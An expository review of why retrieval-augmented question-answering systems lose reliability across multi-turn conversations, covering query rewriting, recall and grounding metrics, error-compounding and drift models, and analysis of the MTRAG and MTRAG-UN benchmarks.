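# How retrieval systems lose reliability over multi-turn conversations

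## How a retrieval system answers in a conversation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which is hard to update or inspect. With retrieved passages, an operator can swap in new documents when the facts change, and a reader can check the answer against its sources. Most tests of RAG systems use single, complete questions. But people increasingly use these systems inside chat assistants, where a question may depend on something from four messages earlier and the text the system has to read grows with every exchange. The usual tests don't measure whether answers become less reliable as the conversation continues.

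### From one question to turn t

Answering a single question is fairly simple. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words. A retriever, the component that searches, turned the question and every chunk into vectors (lists of numbers that roughly encode meaning) and picked the few chunks that best matched the question. A generator, the language model, then produced an answer from the question joined to a retrieved chunk. It processed the chunks separately and combined the results, weighting each chunk by how well it matched. Current systems more often give the model several passages at once.

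A conversation consists of turns, a turn being one user message and the system's reply to it. The history is everything earlier that the system still has before it, messages and replies alike. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ for the reply and $H_t$ for the history up to that point. In notation adapted from Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, the turn then runs like this:

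1. From $u_t$ and $H_t$ the system composes a search query, $x_t$.
2. The retriever $R$ searches the document collection $D$ and returns passages, $r_t = R(x_t; D)$.
3. The language model writes a reply from the history, the new message and the passages, $a_t = \text{LLM}(H_t, u_t, r_t)$.
4. Both $u_t$ and $a_t$ join the history, which becomes $H_{t+1}$.

When a user asks a single question, the system uses that question as the query, and no later turn reads the exchange. In a conversation, the system has to write a query from the latest message and the history, and its reply then becomes part of the history that later turns use. In this scheme, the history doesn't include the retrieved passages, so at turn 5 the system still has its reply from turn 2 but not the evidence behind it.

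Real pipelines add more stages to these steps. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam system that placed second of 38 teams for retrieval in a research competition. A language model rewrites the user's message, a retriever narrows the collection to 1,000 passages, and a second model cuts those to 20. A language model then reorders the 20 using the whole conversation, and the best five go to the answer-writing model along with the history. The reordering step uses the whole conversation because the rewritten message condenses it and may omit a condition the user set earlier.

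### Why the last message can be a bad query

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of human-written conversations, gives an example that later papers have reused. A user asks who the CEO of Apple Inc. is, and the system replies that it is Tim Cook. The user then types "its address?". Those two words are nearly useless as a search query because they fit a passage about any address, and the word that matters, "Apple", is in the previous turn.

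Query reformulation solves this problem by turning the latest message and the history into the text that goes to the retriever. Here a language model rewrites the message as "What is the address of Apple Inc?", a standalone question, meaning one that a reader can understand without the earlier turns. Even this simple example takes some inference, because the rewriter has to connect "its" to the company although Cook was mentioned last.

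Katsis and colleagues found that rewriting the last message worked better than sending it unchanged with all three retrievers they tested. They also tried sending the whole conversation without rewriting, which did consistently worse than sending the last message alone, often because the retriever kept returning the same passages.

### From reading comprehension to chat assistants

Research on context-dependent questions began without any search. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), one crowd worker played a student asking about a section of Wikipedia that only a second worker, the teacher, could see, and the teacher answered with excerpts. The dataset has about 14,000 of these dialogues. In a sample of 100 questions, 86 needed context to make sense. Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Can You Unpack That?*, then had workers rewrite questions from QuAC to stand alone, producing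 a dataset of 40,527 questions called CANARD. They considered a rewrite valid if a correct answer to it was also a correct answer to the original question in its place in the conversation, which is still the natural criterion. For example, "Did they have any children?" became "Did Anna Vissi and Nikos Karvelas have any children together?"

Search was added with the Conversational Assistance Track (CAsT) at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. *CAsT 2019* (Dalton, Xiong and Callan, 2020) describes the track's first year, when systems had to find passages for each turn of a scripted conversation in a collection of roughly 38 million. Later questions in a conversation depended only on the user's own earlier messages. From 2020, they could also refer to the system's replies, according to *From Baseline to Top Performer* (2023). *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational*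 (2020) combined the two lines of work, with a human rewrite for every question and web search to find the answer. Products followed once language models could write the replies. Google began to put AI-generated answers at the top of its results page in 2024, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). RAG now runs inside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Scoring the search and the answer

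Recall@k is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k retrieved. Suppose human assessors have marked four passages as relevant to the question about Apple's address, and the system's first five results contain two of them. Recall@5 is then 2/4, or 0.5. A benchmark reports the average Recall@k over all its questions.

Recall ignores order within the first k. The ranking score nDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain) runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant passages near the top. In a common form, each result at rank $i$ earns its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with rank,

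$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and nDCG@k is that sum divided by the sum for a perfect ordering. If the two passages in the example sit at ranks 1 and 4, nDCG@5 is about 0.56. At ranks 4 and 5 it is about 0.32, although Recall@5 is 0.5 both times. The grades can be yes or no, as here, or finer: the CAsT assessors used a scale from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 4 for a perfect answer.

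Grounding, unlike the previous two numbers, describes the reply itself. It is the degree to which the retrieved or cited passages support an answer's claims. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a typical way to measure it. A language model checks whether each statement in the answer follows from the passages, and the score is the fraction that do, so an answer with four supported statements out of five scores 0.8. Many papers call this score "faithfulness", which can be confusing because *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for something stricter, whether the model actually relied on the document it cites, which an ordinary grounding score cannot determine.

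A correct answer need not be grounded in the retrieved documents. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for Germany's capital could answer "Berlin" from training alone, then cite a document that only praises the city's nightlife. The answer would be right, but the citation wouldn't support it. Lewis and colleagues had earlier found that, on one set of questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A grounded answer can also be wrong if it closely follows a retrieved page that is mistaken.

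In a deployed product, the gap between correct answers and supported ones can be wide. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of Google's AI Overviews answered a set of factual test questions correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited sources. This standard is harsh, since one unsupported aside fails the whole answer, and the check covered only the text fragments that Google linked to, while the model may have read more. Oumi also sells tools for detecting unsupported claims. A third of individual claims lacked support in Oumi's data, compared with one in nine in the analysis covered by Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. The level of support therefore depends a good deal on the questions and the way of counting, and a grounding score from one study does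 not transfer to another.

### Where a turn can fail

The rewritten query can be fluent but have the wrong meaning. An early rewriting model that Elgohary and colleagues trained should have produced a question about how many games the Cardinals won while Ozzie Smith played for them. Instead it produced "How many games did Ozzie Smith win?" A search engine will return results for that query without flagging the error.

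Even with a good query, the model may not get the right passage. The retriever may rank it fortieth when the model receives only the first five, or the collection may not contain it.

A system can retrieve a relevant passage and still fail to use it in its answer. The Star reports that Google's AI Overview, asked when Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, said there was no record of his induction, even though it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him as an inductee.

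Finally, later turns can treat an earlier error as fact, which is called premise carry-over. Suppose the first reply in the Apple example had named Steve Jobs as the current CEO, and the user had then asked where he was born. A competent rewriter would insert Jobs's name into the question, a competent retriever would find good passages about him, and the model would report their content accurately. The user would get the wrong man's birthplace, even though the second turn would have excellent retrieval and grounding scores.

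Researchers separate these failures by replacing one stage with a perfect substitute. Katsis and colleagues give the model the passages that annotators marked as relevant, so any remaining errors don't come from the retriever. CAsT did the same for queries by using ones rewritten by hand. Among the 2019 entries that used the raw messages, average nDCG@3 fell from about 0.30 at the first turn to 0.23 at the eighth, while entries that used the rewritten queries ended with scores statistically no different from their first-turn scores. This suggests that the query is the main cause of the decline, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The two groups of entries came from partly different teams with different search engines, and the decline was uneven, with turn 7 statistically no worse than turn 1.

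A single-turn test can detect missing passages and unused ones, because both occur with lone questions. It barely tests how a system composes queries, since there is no history to draw on; at most it shows how a retriever handles awkward wording. It cannot detect premise carry-over. It may also understate how often retrieved passages go unused. Handa and Azad looked at cases where a system retrieved every supporting passage both when a question arrived whole and when it arrived in pieces. The answers in the piecemeal version still scored 11.6 points lower on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

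A multi-turn test can still miss errors carried over from earlier turns. Models tested on QuAC receive the correct earlier answers as their history, and the MTRAG annotators repaired the system's reply on 92% of turns before continuing the conversation. This corrected history, called a gold history, keeps a model's own mistakes out of its later turns. To include those mistakes, a test has to use a predicted history, which consists of the replies the system actually gave. The choice of history also affects grounding scores. Katsis and colleagues count a reply as faithful if it agrees with the passages or with earlier turns. This is harmless when annotators have corrected those turns, but would reward repeating an error when they have not.

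### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*Later turns score lower than first turns.* On MTRAG, the best retriever, with rewriting, reached a Recall@5 of 0.89 on opening questions and 0.47 on later ones. These scores come from different kinds of questions, though. The openers came from a prepared set, while annotators wrote the follow-ups during the conversation and tried to steer them towards new passages. Unresolved pronouns explain little of the gap, because later questions that could be understood alone still scored only 0.48. Lupart and colleagues, however, saw no clear decline in retrieval as conversations went on, though the quality of their system's answers did fall.

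Retrieval systems score lower on the same question when the user spreads it over several turns. Handa and Azad tested this with 750 questions that each require combining several facts, giving them to the systems either whole or one clue at a time. Splitting up the questions lowered F1 by an average of 11.7% when the search query contained all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it contained only the latest. Handa and Azad point out that benchmarks like MTRAG have no single-turn version of each conversation, so they can't be used to separate the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the questions. However, the conversations in their own test were artificial, because a language model played the user and gave out the clues on a schedule.

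*Deployed conversations are less reliable than single-turn scores suggest.* This is the claim that matters to users, and it does not follow from either of the others. Real users notice a bad answer and rephrase, or ask follow-ups that are easier than those in benchmarks. They may also confidently repeat an error back to the system. The single-turn scores used for comparison can also be too high or too low; Google objected to the Oumi figures on the grounds that the test questions do not resemble what people search for. Oumi examined a live product but sent it one question at a time. Evidence for this claim has to come from real conversations in which someone has checked the answers.

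## What theory predicts about errors over many turns

If a system answers 95% of single questions correctly, its reliability over an eight-turn conversation depends on how its errors relate to each other. They may be unrelated, or one may lead to the next. The system may also drift away from what the user asked for, or the user may never have given enough information for a correct answer. Each possibility implies a different pattern of errors across turns, which experiments can look for.

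### Independent errors

Suppose a system answers every turn correctly with probability $p$, whatever happened before. Accuracy is then the same at turn 8 as at turn 1. But the chance that a conversation of $n$ turns contains no error at all is

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ turns}) = p^n,$$

which at $p = 0.95$ and eight turns is about 0.66. One conversation in three would contain a wrong answer, even though the single-turn score was correct and the system never got worse. How much this matters depends on the user. Someone with eight unrelated questions gets 7.6 right answers on average, as the score promised. Someone who needs eight figures for a tax return needs all of them to be right.

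Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to estimate how long a task can get before the success rate falls to some level $s$, which is roughly $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. The chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 14 steps when $p = 0.95$ and at 69 steps when $p = 0.99$, so a small gain in accuracy on single questions can make a long exchange much more likely to stay free of errors. They assume that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. The last assumption matters when one error ruins the final result, as in a long calculation. In question answering, turn 5 can be right even if turn 4 was wrong, so $p^n$ is the chance that all $n$ answers are right and does not measure accuracy at turn $n$.

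It is hard to tell from data whether the error rate is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that it roughly was for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. On 170 mostly technical tasks, a fixed chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human explained the results about as well as a more complicated curve. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such curves can't show a falling rate either, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same shape.

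The same problem arises with conversations. Suppose a system never errs in half of its conversations and is right 90% of the time in the other half. Average accuracy is 95% at every turn, as before, but 72% of eight-turn conversations are now free of errors instead of 66%. The system also errs 10% of the time after a wrong answer and only 5% of the time after a right one. This is because a wrong answer is a sign that the topic is hard, though it looks as if errors cause further errors. Repeated runs of the same conversation would help show how far failures are concentrated in particular conversations. Zhao makes this argument for agent tasks.

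A good fit to $p^n$ doesn't prove that accuracy per step is constant either. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on artificial multi-step tasks and found that a geometric curve, the shape of $p^n$, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Averages can also mislead. Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 at eight steps from a mean reliability of 0.61 per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 0.02. Averaging over models of very different reliability might explain the gap, though Mittal doesn't give this explanation.

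### Errors that lead to further errors

The next simplest model lets each answer depend on whether the previous one was right. Call $e$ the chance of an error after a right answer, and $r$ the chance of recovery, meaning a right answer after a wrong one. If $a_t$ is the share of conversations in which the answer at turn $t$ is right, then

$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t).$$

The first term counts conversations that stay right and the second counts those that recover. Accuracy stops changing when as many conversations go wrong as recover, that is, when $e\,a^* = r\,(1-a^*)$. Solving for $a^*$ gives the long-run accuracy,

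$$a^* = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

Each turn multiplies the distance from this level by $1-e-r$. With hypothetical values of $e = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$, and every conversation starting in the right state, accuracy falls from 0.90 at turn 1 to 0.83 at turn 2, 0.78 at turn 3 and about 0.69 at turn 8, and levels off at 0.67. Most of the decline in such a system would happen early, so a test of four or five turns would catch much of it.

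Changing only the recovery rate gives the independent model at one extreme and permanent failure at the other:

| Illustration with $e = 0.1$ | Accuracy at turn 1 | Accuracy at turn 8 | Long-run accuracy | Eight turns without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors ($r = 0.9$) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Slow recovery ($r = 0.2$) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| No recovery ($r = 0$) | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

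The last column is the same in every row because recovery matters only after an error. A study that reports only the share of flawless conversations therefore can't distinguish these cases. It would have to report accuracy at each turn, and preferably what happens after an error.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) fitted this chain to real models. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question and then replied "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row. Transition rates estimated on 80% of the questions predicted accuracy on the rest fairly well. With "Think again" on mathematics problems, the prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy can also rise in such a chain if it starts below $r/(e+r)$, and GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy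 on a very hard exam rose by about two points from roughly 10%.

The long-run figures call for more caution because they are partly extrapolated. Under the "Are you sure?" prompt, Gemini's accuracy was 41.4% at the first turn, and the lowest value He and colleagues observed in ten turns was 36.4%. The fitted long-run accuracy was 25.8%. Re-asking one question under pressure also differs from an ordinary conversation, where each turn brings a new question and some are harder than others.

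*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real patients' follow-up questions. The models gave a wrong answer after 6–22% of their correct answers and after 35–44% of their wrong ones. This implies far more recovery than in the illustration, if a partly correct answer counts as a recovery. Most of the decline over turns remained when physicians' answers replaced the models' own earlier replies, so harder follow-ups explain more of the decline than contagion does.

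The recovery rate may not be constant. In the reasoning games of *TurnBench-MS* (2025), the chance of a wrong conclusion rose from about 65–70% one round after an error to nearly 100% by the fifth. If errors become harder to recover from over time, accuracy would end up below the level given by $r/(e+r)$ with early recovery rates. But the mixing problem could also explain the rise, because the games still going wrong after five rounds may be the hardest ones.

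### Drift with and without a limit

Context drift is the gradual departure of a system's behaviour from what the user's current goal requires as the history grows. A reply may ignore a condition from turn 1 or answer in the wrong style, failures that "right" and "wrong" describe only crudely. A common view is that drift builds up. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes early errors as tending to "persist and amplify" through later dialogue, and *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a system's outputs become its inputs, so that small biases compound. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) had earlier attributed drift to a model giving less and less weight to its opening instructions as text piles up after them.

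Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a level. They compare the model under test with a reference model that has the same history and a statement of the original goal. At each turn both models assign probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), $q_t$ for the tested model and $p_t$ for the reference. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

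$$D_t = D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t) = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ. Drift then changes from turn to turn according to

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic push, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If $g_t$ is a positive constant and nobody intervenes, drift grows without limit. If $g_t$ turns negative once drift is large, there is an equilibrium $D^*$ where the push is zero, and without corrections the distance from it satisfies

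$$|D_t - D^*| \le \lambda^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

with $\epsilon$ the largest possible size of the noise. The two-state chain has the same form, with $\lambda = 1-e-r$ and no noise. An equilibrium need not be a good one, of course. In the illustration above it meant being wrong a third of the time.

Dongre and colleagues had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, a formal tone, a word limit) while the user kept asking for something more casual. They also used simulated shopping and airline conversations in which the tested models played the customer. The models' divergence from the reference model, GPT-4.1, fluctuated but did not climb steadily. They regressed the change in divergence on its current level, $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$, and found a negative slope $b$ in every case, which they interpreted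 as a force pulling the models back.

The data do not support so strong a reading. If drift were only noise around a fixed average, independent from turn to turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one and the slope would be near −1. Several of the fitted slopes are close to that. The bound also requires a slope between −1 and 0, since $\lambda = 1+b$, and only one of the six reported slopes lies in this range. Another, −2.44 for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, would make swings around the equilibrium grow. Reminders were supposed to lower the equilibrium, but for Llama-3.1-70B the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The data support only the simpler observation that divergence showed no runaway growth over a handful of turns. Dongre and colleagues say that divergence measures distance from GPT-4.1, not correctness, so a model could hold a steady distance while its answers were wrong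 throughout.

Eight turns are also too few to rule out a slow rise. *AMEL* (2026) tested histories of 5 to 50 earlier judgements, of which 90% were "yes" or 90% were "no" in the biased conditions. The effect on the next judgement did not grow with the length of the history. This fits the idea of a limit, but a series of separate judgements is not much like a conversation with a developing goal.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) makes a theoretical argument for the opposite claim. It argues that drift can slow down but never reverse while the history stays in place, because the system can still draw on material from before a correction. This doesn't follow, since old text can remain in the history but lose its influence once the user has overruled it. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, a model broke the word limit at turns 2 and 3 but returned to it at turn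 4 after a reminder, with the earlier replies still in its history. The weaker claim that old material makes a relapse more likely is more plausible.

### Ambiguity in what users say

So far the user has played almost no part. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, locate the problem there. They split performance into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

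$$P(R \mid C_t) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C_t),$$

where $R$ is the reply, $C_t$ the conversation so far and $I$ a possible intention. The formula rests on the premise that once the intention is known, the rest of the conversation no longer affects the reply. They add that people leave things out, so the conversation is compatible with several intentions, and that a model in doubt falls back on what an average user would mean. A larger model would only have a better picture of the average user. Hence their conclusion that scale alone can't remove the loss.

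Liu and colleagues use a benchmark by Laban and colleagues that, like Handa and Azad's test, gives the same task either whole (FULL) or one clue per turn (SHARDED). Liu and colleagues describe the relative loss as remarkably constant across models, at about 60%, which they attribute to that shared picture of the average user. But the losses in their own runs don't look constant. The average loss was 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for GPT-5.2. It also varied widely by task, with DeepSeek losing 16% on mathematics and 54% on database queries. The strongest models clearly still lose performance, but three models from different families can't show how scale affects the loss.

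The larger difficulty is that, by the last turn, each conversation in this benchmark contains everything the user wants. Annotators checked that the clues together meant the same as the full question. Liu and colleagues concede that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how they apply. The theory doesn't rule out fixing this failure of interpretation with better training. Their own remedy, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear instruction, recovers part of the loss from the same clues. The argument about a hard limit applies to a different case, where the user never supplies the detail.

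The premise that history stops mattering once the intention is clear also fails in at least one setting. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as each turn named another word. The request was unambiguous, yet accuracy per turn fell, and models that answered without reasoning first did worse when their history contained more errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which used GPT-4o to classify errors, likewise traces 70–90% of multi-turn errors to the model's earlier replies. The two explanations can overlap, since a bad early reply may have come from a wrong guess about what the user meant.

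Searching helps with ambiguity only when the documents contain the missing information. Suppose an employee asks a company assistant "how many days of leave do I get?". If the handbook has one policy, retrieving it resolves the question. If there are separate policies for France and Germany, a good search reveals that the question is ambiguous but not where the employee works. A search based on the wrong guess could make things worse, because the answer would cite a real policy for the wrong country. Liu and colleagues tested a memory tool that retrieves facts from the conversation, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5. But those facts were already in the model's context, so the result is weak evidence about searching for new ones.

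If a system can ask for a missing detail, the user can supply it in one reply. The supposed limit then depends on whether the system is designed and trained to ask. Liu and colleagues respond that users want an immediate answer and that training for helpfulness discourages questions. This is true of many assistants, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Asking can also go badly. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists models that reopen points the user has already settled, or ask the user to confirm what they have correctly inferred. In simulated programming conversations, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that clarifying questions made a model's solutions agree with one another, but sometimes on the wrong program.

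## Benchmarks built from human-written conversations

On MTRAG, the IBM benchmark that supplied the Apple example, retrieval gets much worse after the first turn. The conversation itself may be the cause, or the later questions may simply be harder. People wrote the opening questions and the follow-ups through different processes, so deciding between these explanations requires knowing how each kind was written.

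### How annotators built MTRAG

Thirteen professional annotators wrote the conversations by talking to a live RAG system. Elser, a retriever from the search company Elastic, fetched the passages, and the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B drafted the replies. After typing a question, an annotator removed irrelevant passages, searched for better ones and corrected the reply. Annotators could search with any terms, including words from the answer. A conversation typically took 30 to 60 minutes, according to Katsis and colleagues.

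Reviewers then rejected 16 of the 126 conversations because they were incoherent or kept leading back to the same passages. They also repaired 264 replies. The remaining 110 conversations have between 3 and 12 turns, averaging 7.7. They draw on four document collections: Wikipedia pages, forum posts about personal finance, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical documentation. The smallest collection has about 50,000 passages and the largest about 183,000.

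Each of the 842 turns is a separate test question. The system receives the corrected conversation up to that point (a gold history) and must handle the next message. Retrieval scores cover only the 777 questions for which the annotators marked at least one passage as relevant.

### Retrieval after the first turn

With query rewriting, Elser's Recall@5 fell from 0.89 on 102 opening questions to 0.47 on 675 later ones. Katsis and colleagues gave the same figures in their preprint and in the journal version, and a gap this large between groups of this size is not due to chance. But the later questions form a single group, with turn 2 counted alongside turn 12, so the figures can't show whether retrieval keeps getting worse or drops once and then stays level. The theories of accumulating and levelling errors differ on this point.

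Unresolved references to earlier turns account for very little of the 0.42 gap between the first turn and later turns. Among the later questions, the 555 standalone ones scored 0.48 and the 120 non-standalone ones scored 0.42. If the non-standalone questions had also scored 0.48, the average for later turns would have risen by only about 0.01.

A second benchmark from much the same team, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The team deliberately collected more questions that depend on earlier turns and used a newer model to rewrite them. After rewriting, the 214 non-standalone questions reached a Recall@5 of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the 254 standalone ones. Rewriting had evidently removed the disadvantage of depending on earlier turns, but both kinds of question remained far harder than MTRAG's opening questions.

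A question can be a complete sentence and still depend on earlier turns. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an MTRAG conversation about Watson Assistant, IBM's tool for building chatbots, in which the user asks "Are dialogue skills necessary?" The question has no pronoun to resolve, but only the earlier turns reveal which product it is about. If the annotators counted such questions as standalone, the comparison understates how much the later questions rely on context.

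Other explanations concern how the conversations were created. Each began with a seed question. For the Wikipedia and finance collections, the seeds came from existing question-answering datasets built on those documents. For the other two, annotators wrote them from documents the researchers had selected. Most opening questions therefore probably had a known answer in the collection, and many may have shared its wording. For follow-ups, annotators wrote the question before seeing the passages.

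This matters beyond MTRAG because single-turn benchmarks often get their questions from the documents in the same way. Part of the gap may therefore arise because 0.89 overstates how well retrieval handles first questions, rather than because conversation makes retrieval worse. Retrieval might work no better for an unprepared first question than for questions in later turns.

The annotators were also told to write questions that followed naturally from one another but didn't all lead to the same few passages. The average conversation has 20.9 relevant passages in total, of which 16.9 are different. Real users may well ask three questions in a row about one page, which would make retrieval easier. The instruction may also have led annotators to ask about less central parts of a topic, where the collection has less relevant material.

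Finally, Elser, one of the retrievers being tested, was also used to build the benchmark. Katsis and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards Elser, because annotators saw its results first. Elser leads by a wide margin, with an overall Recall@5 of 0.52 against 0.37 for the runner-up, BGE. This bias should raise Elser's scores at every turn, but it could also widen the gap between the first turn and the rest. When annotators wanted variety, they could add passages found with other search terms, many of which Elser would not have returned for the question itself. They had no need to do this at the first turn, when there was nothing earlier to vary from. This explanation is conjecture, but counting the hand-added passages at each turn would test it.

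Katsis and colleagues say the annotators very likely missed some relevant passages too. A retriever that finds one of these gets no credit. If annotators missed more of them for the less prepared questions, that would also lower the later scores. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so together they could explain most of the gap or only a modest part of it.

### Answers with the correct passages

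Katsis and colleagues gave nine models the passages that annotators had marked as relevant, and answers still got worse after the first turn, so poor retrieval can't be the whole problem. They used three scores, each between 0 and 1. One is the usual grounding score. The overlap score combines three measures of how closely the answer matches the passages and the annotators' corrected answer. The judge score is the median rating from four language models that compare the answer with the corrected one. If the documents don't contain the answer to a question, a model gets 1 for saying so and 0 for answering anyway.

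Averaged over the nine models, the three scores tell different stories:

| With correct passages | Models, first turn | Models, later turns | Annotators' answers, first turn | Annotators' answers, later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding score | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Overlap score | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Judge score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Grounding fell for every model, and it fell most for Mixtral 8x22B, from 0.82 to 0.58. The judge score hardly changed, and it rose slightly for two of the smallest models. So the models seem to have added more unsupported material in later turns without moving much further from the right answer, at least according to the judge score, which comes from other language models.

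The fall in grounding may be an artifact of the scoring. MTRAG allows answers to draw on earlier turns as well as the passages, so a score that checks only the passages would count a correct fact repeated from turn 2 as unsupported. But the annotators' answers were scored the same way and lost only three points, so this explanation holds only if the models relied on the history much more than the annotators did.

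The mix of questions probably explains more. GPT-4o's grounding score was 0.82 on questions that the passages fully answered, 0.53 on those they partly answered and 0.20 on those they did not answer. The last two groups make up about 15% of MTRAG and probably occur mainly in later turns, since seed questions mostly had answers. In the extreme case, if every opening question were fully answerable, GPT-4o's score on the later answerable questions would be about 0.81, compared with 0.86 on the opening ones. The kinds of question asked would then account for more than half of its overall fall from 0.86 to 0.74.

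How much these scores matter to readers is also unclear. Katsis and colleagues had people compare answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the annotators on 159 test questions. The grounding score had almost no correlation with people's preferences (0.01), and the judge score had a weak one (0.33). The grounding score did agree reasonably well with people's own ratings of grounding, so people choosing between two answers seem to care more about other things.

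Bad retrieval lowers answer quality further. Katsis and colleagues tested 426 questions with at most two relevant passages under three conditions: only the correct passages, the correct passages plus enough other search results to make five, and the top five search results alone. GPT-4o's judge scores were 0.73, 0.68 and 0.66, respectively. Most of the drop came from the added search results, even though the correct passages were still included. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.70, 0.68 and 0.63, so missing passages lowered its score more than irrelevant ones did.

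The annotators' answers had a grounding score of 0.86 when compared with the correct passages, but the same answers scored 0.67 when compared with the retrieved passages. The drop helps show how much supporting evidence the search missed.

### Questions the documents cannot settle

MTRAG-UN includes more cases where the right response is something other than an answer. Its annotators produced 666 conversations using the same procedure as before. It adds two document collections, taken from the websites of banks and telecommunications companies, to the original four. Questions that the documents answer only partly or not at all make up 28% of the test, compared with 15% in MTRAG. The test also includes underspecified questions, which leave out a detail needed to determine what the user wants.

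In one example from Bondarenko and colleagues, the user asks when "the season" of the television series Grey's Anatomy began and ended, but the passages describe five different seasons, so the system should ask which one the user means. Rosenthal and colleagues base the form of such replies on the number of possible meanings. The system should briefly answer each one if there are two or three, list them if there are four to eight, and ask the user directly if there are more. Every such reply must also end with a request for the missing information.

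The benchmark tests one turn from each conversation. These turns were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so only 8% of them are openers. The benchmark is useful for comparing systems, but nearly useless for comparing performance across turns. A researcher can't follow a system through a single conversation, and a low overall score may reflect the choice of difficult turns. The conversations averaged eight turns, but the benchmark cuts each one off at its test question, leaving a little over 2,800 turns in total, or about four per question.

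Elser again did best, with an overall Recall@5 of 0.49 after rewriting. Recall was 0.32 on the banking pages and 0.39 on the telecommunications pages, against an average of 0.52 on the other collections. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the banking and telecommunications documents are longer and that rival companies have very similar pages, for instance about checking accounts. A RAG system on a company's own website would not search competitors' pages, though it may well search near-identical pages about the company's own products.

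Newer models are better at declining unanswerable questions. In the original MTRAG tests, GPT-4o scored 0.20 on these questions, and Mixtral 8x22B scored zero. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.44, but partly because it refused too many answerable questions. In the MTRAG-UN tests, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models often responded that they had no answer, which Rosenthal and colleagues call "a stark improvement".

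The improvement was measured on an easy version of the problem, however. When the researchers supply the correct passages, an unanswerable question comes with no passages, and the instructions tell the model what to say if it can't find an answer. A deployed search tool nearly always returns something, so the model has to detect that five plausible passages don't contain the answer. Even in the easy version, Bondarenko and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer 79% of unanswerable questions, but Qwen2.5-32B declined only 24%.

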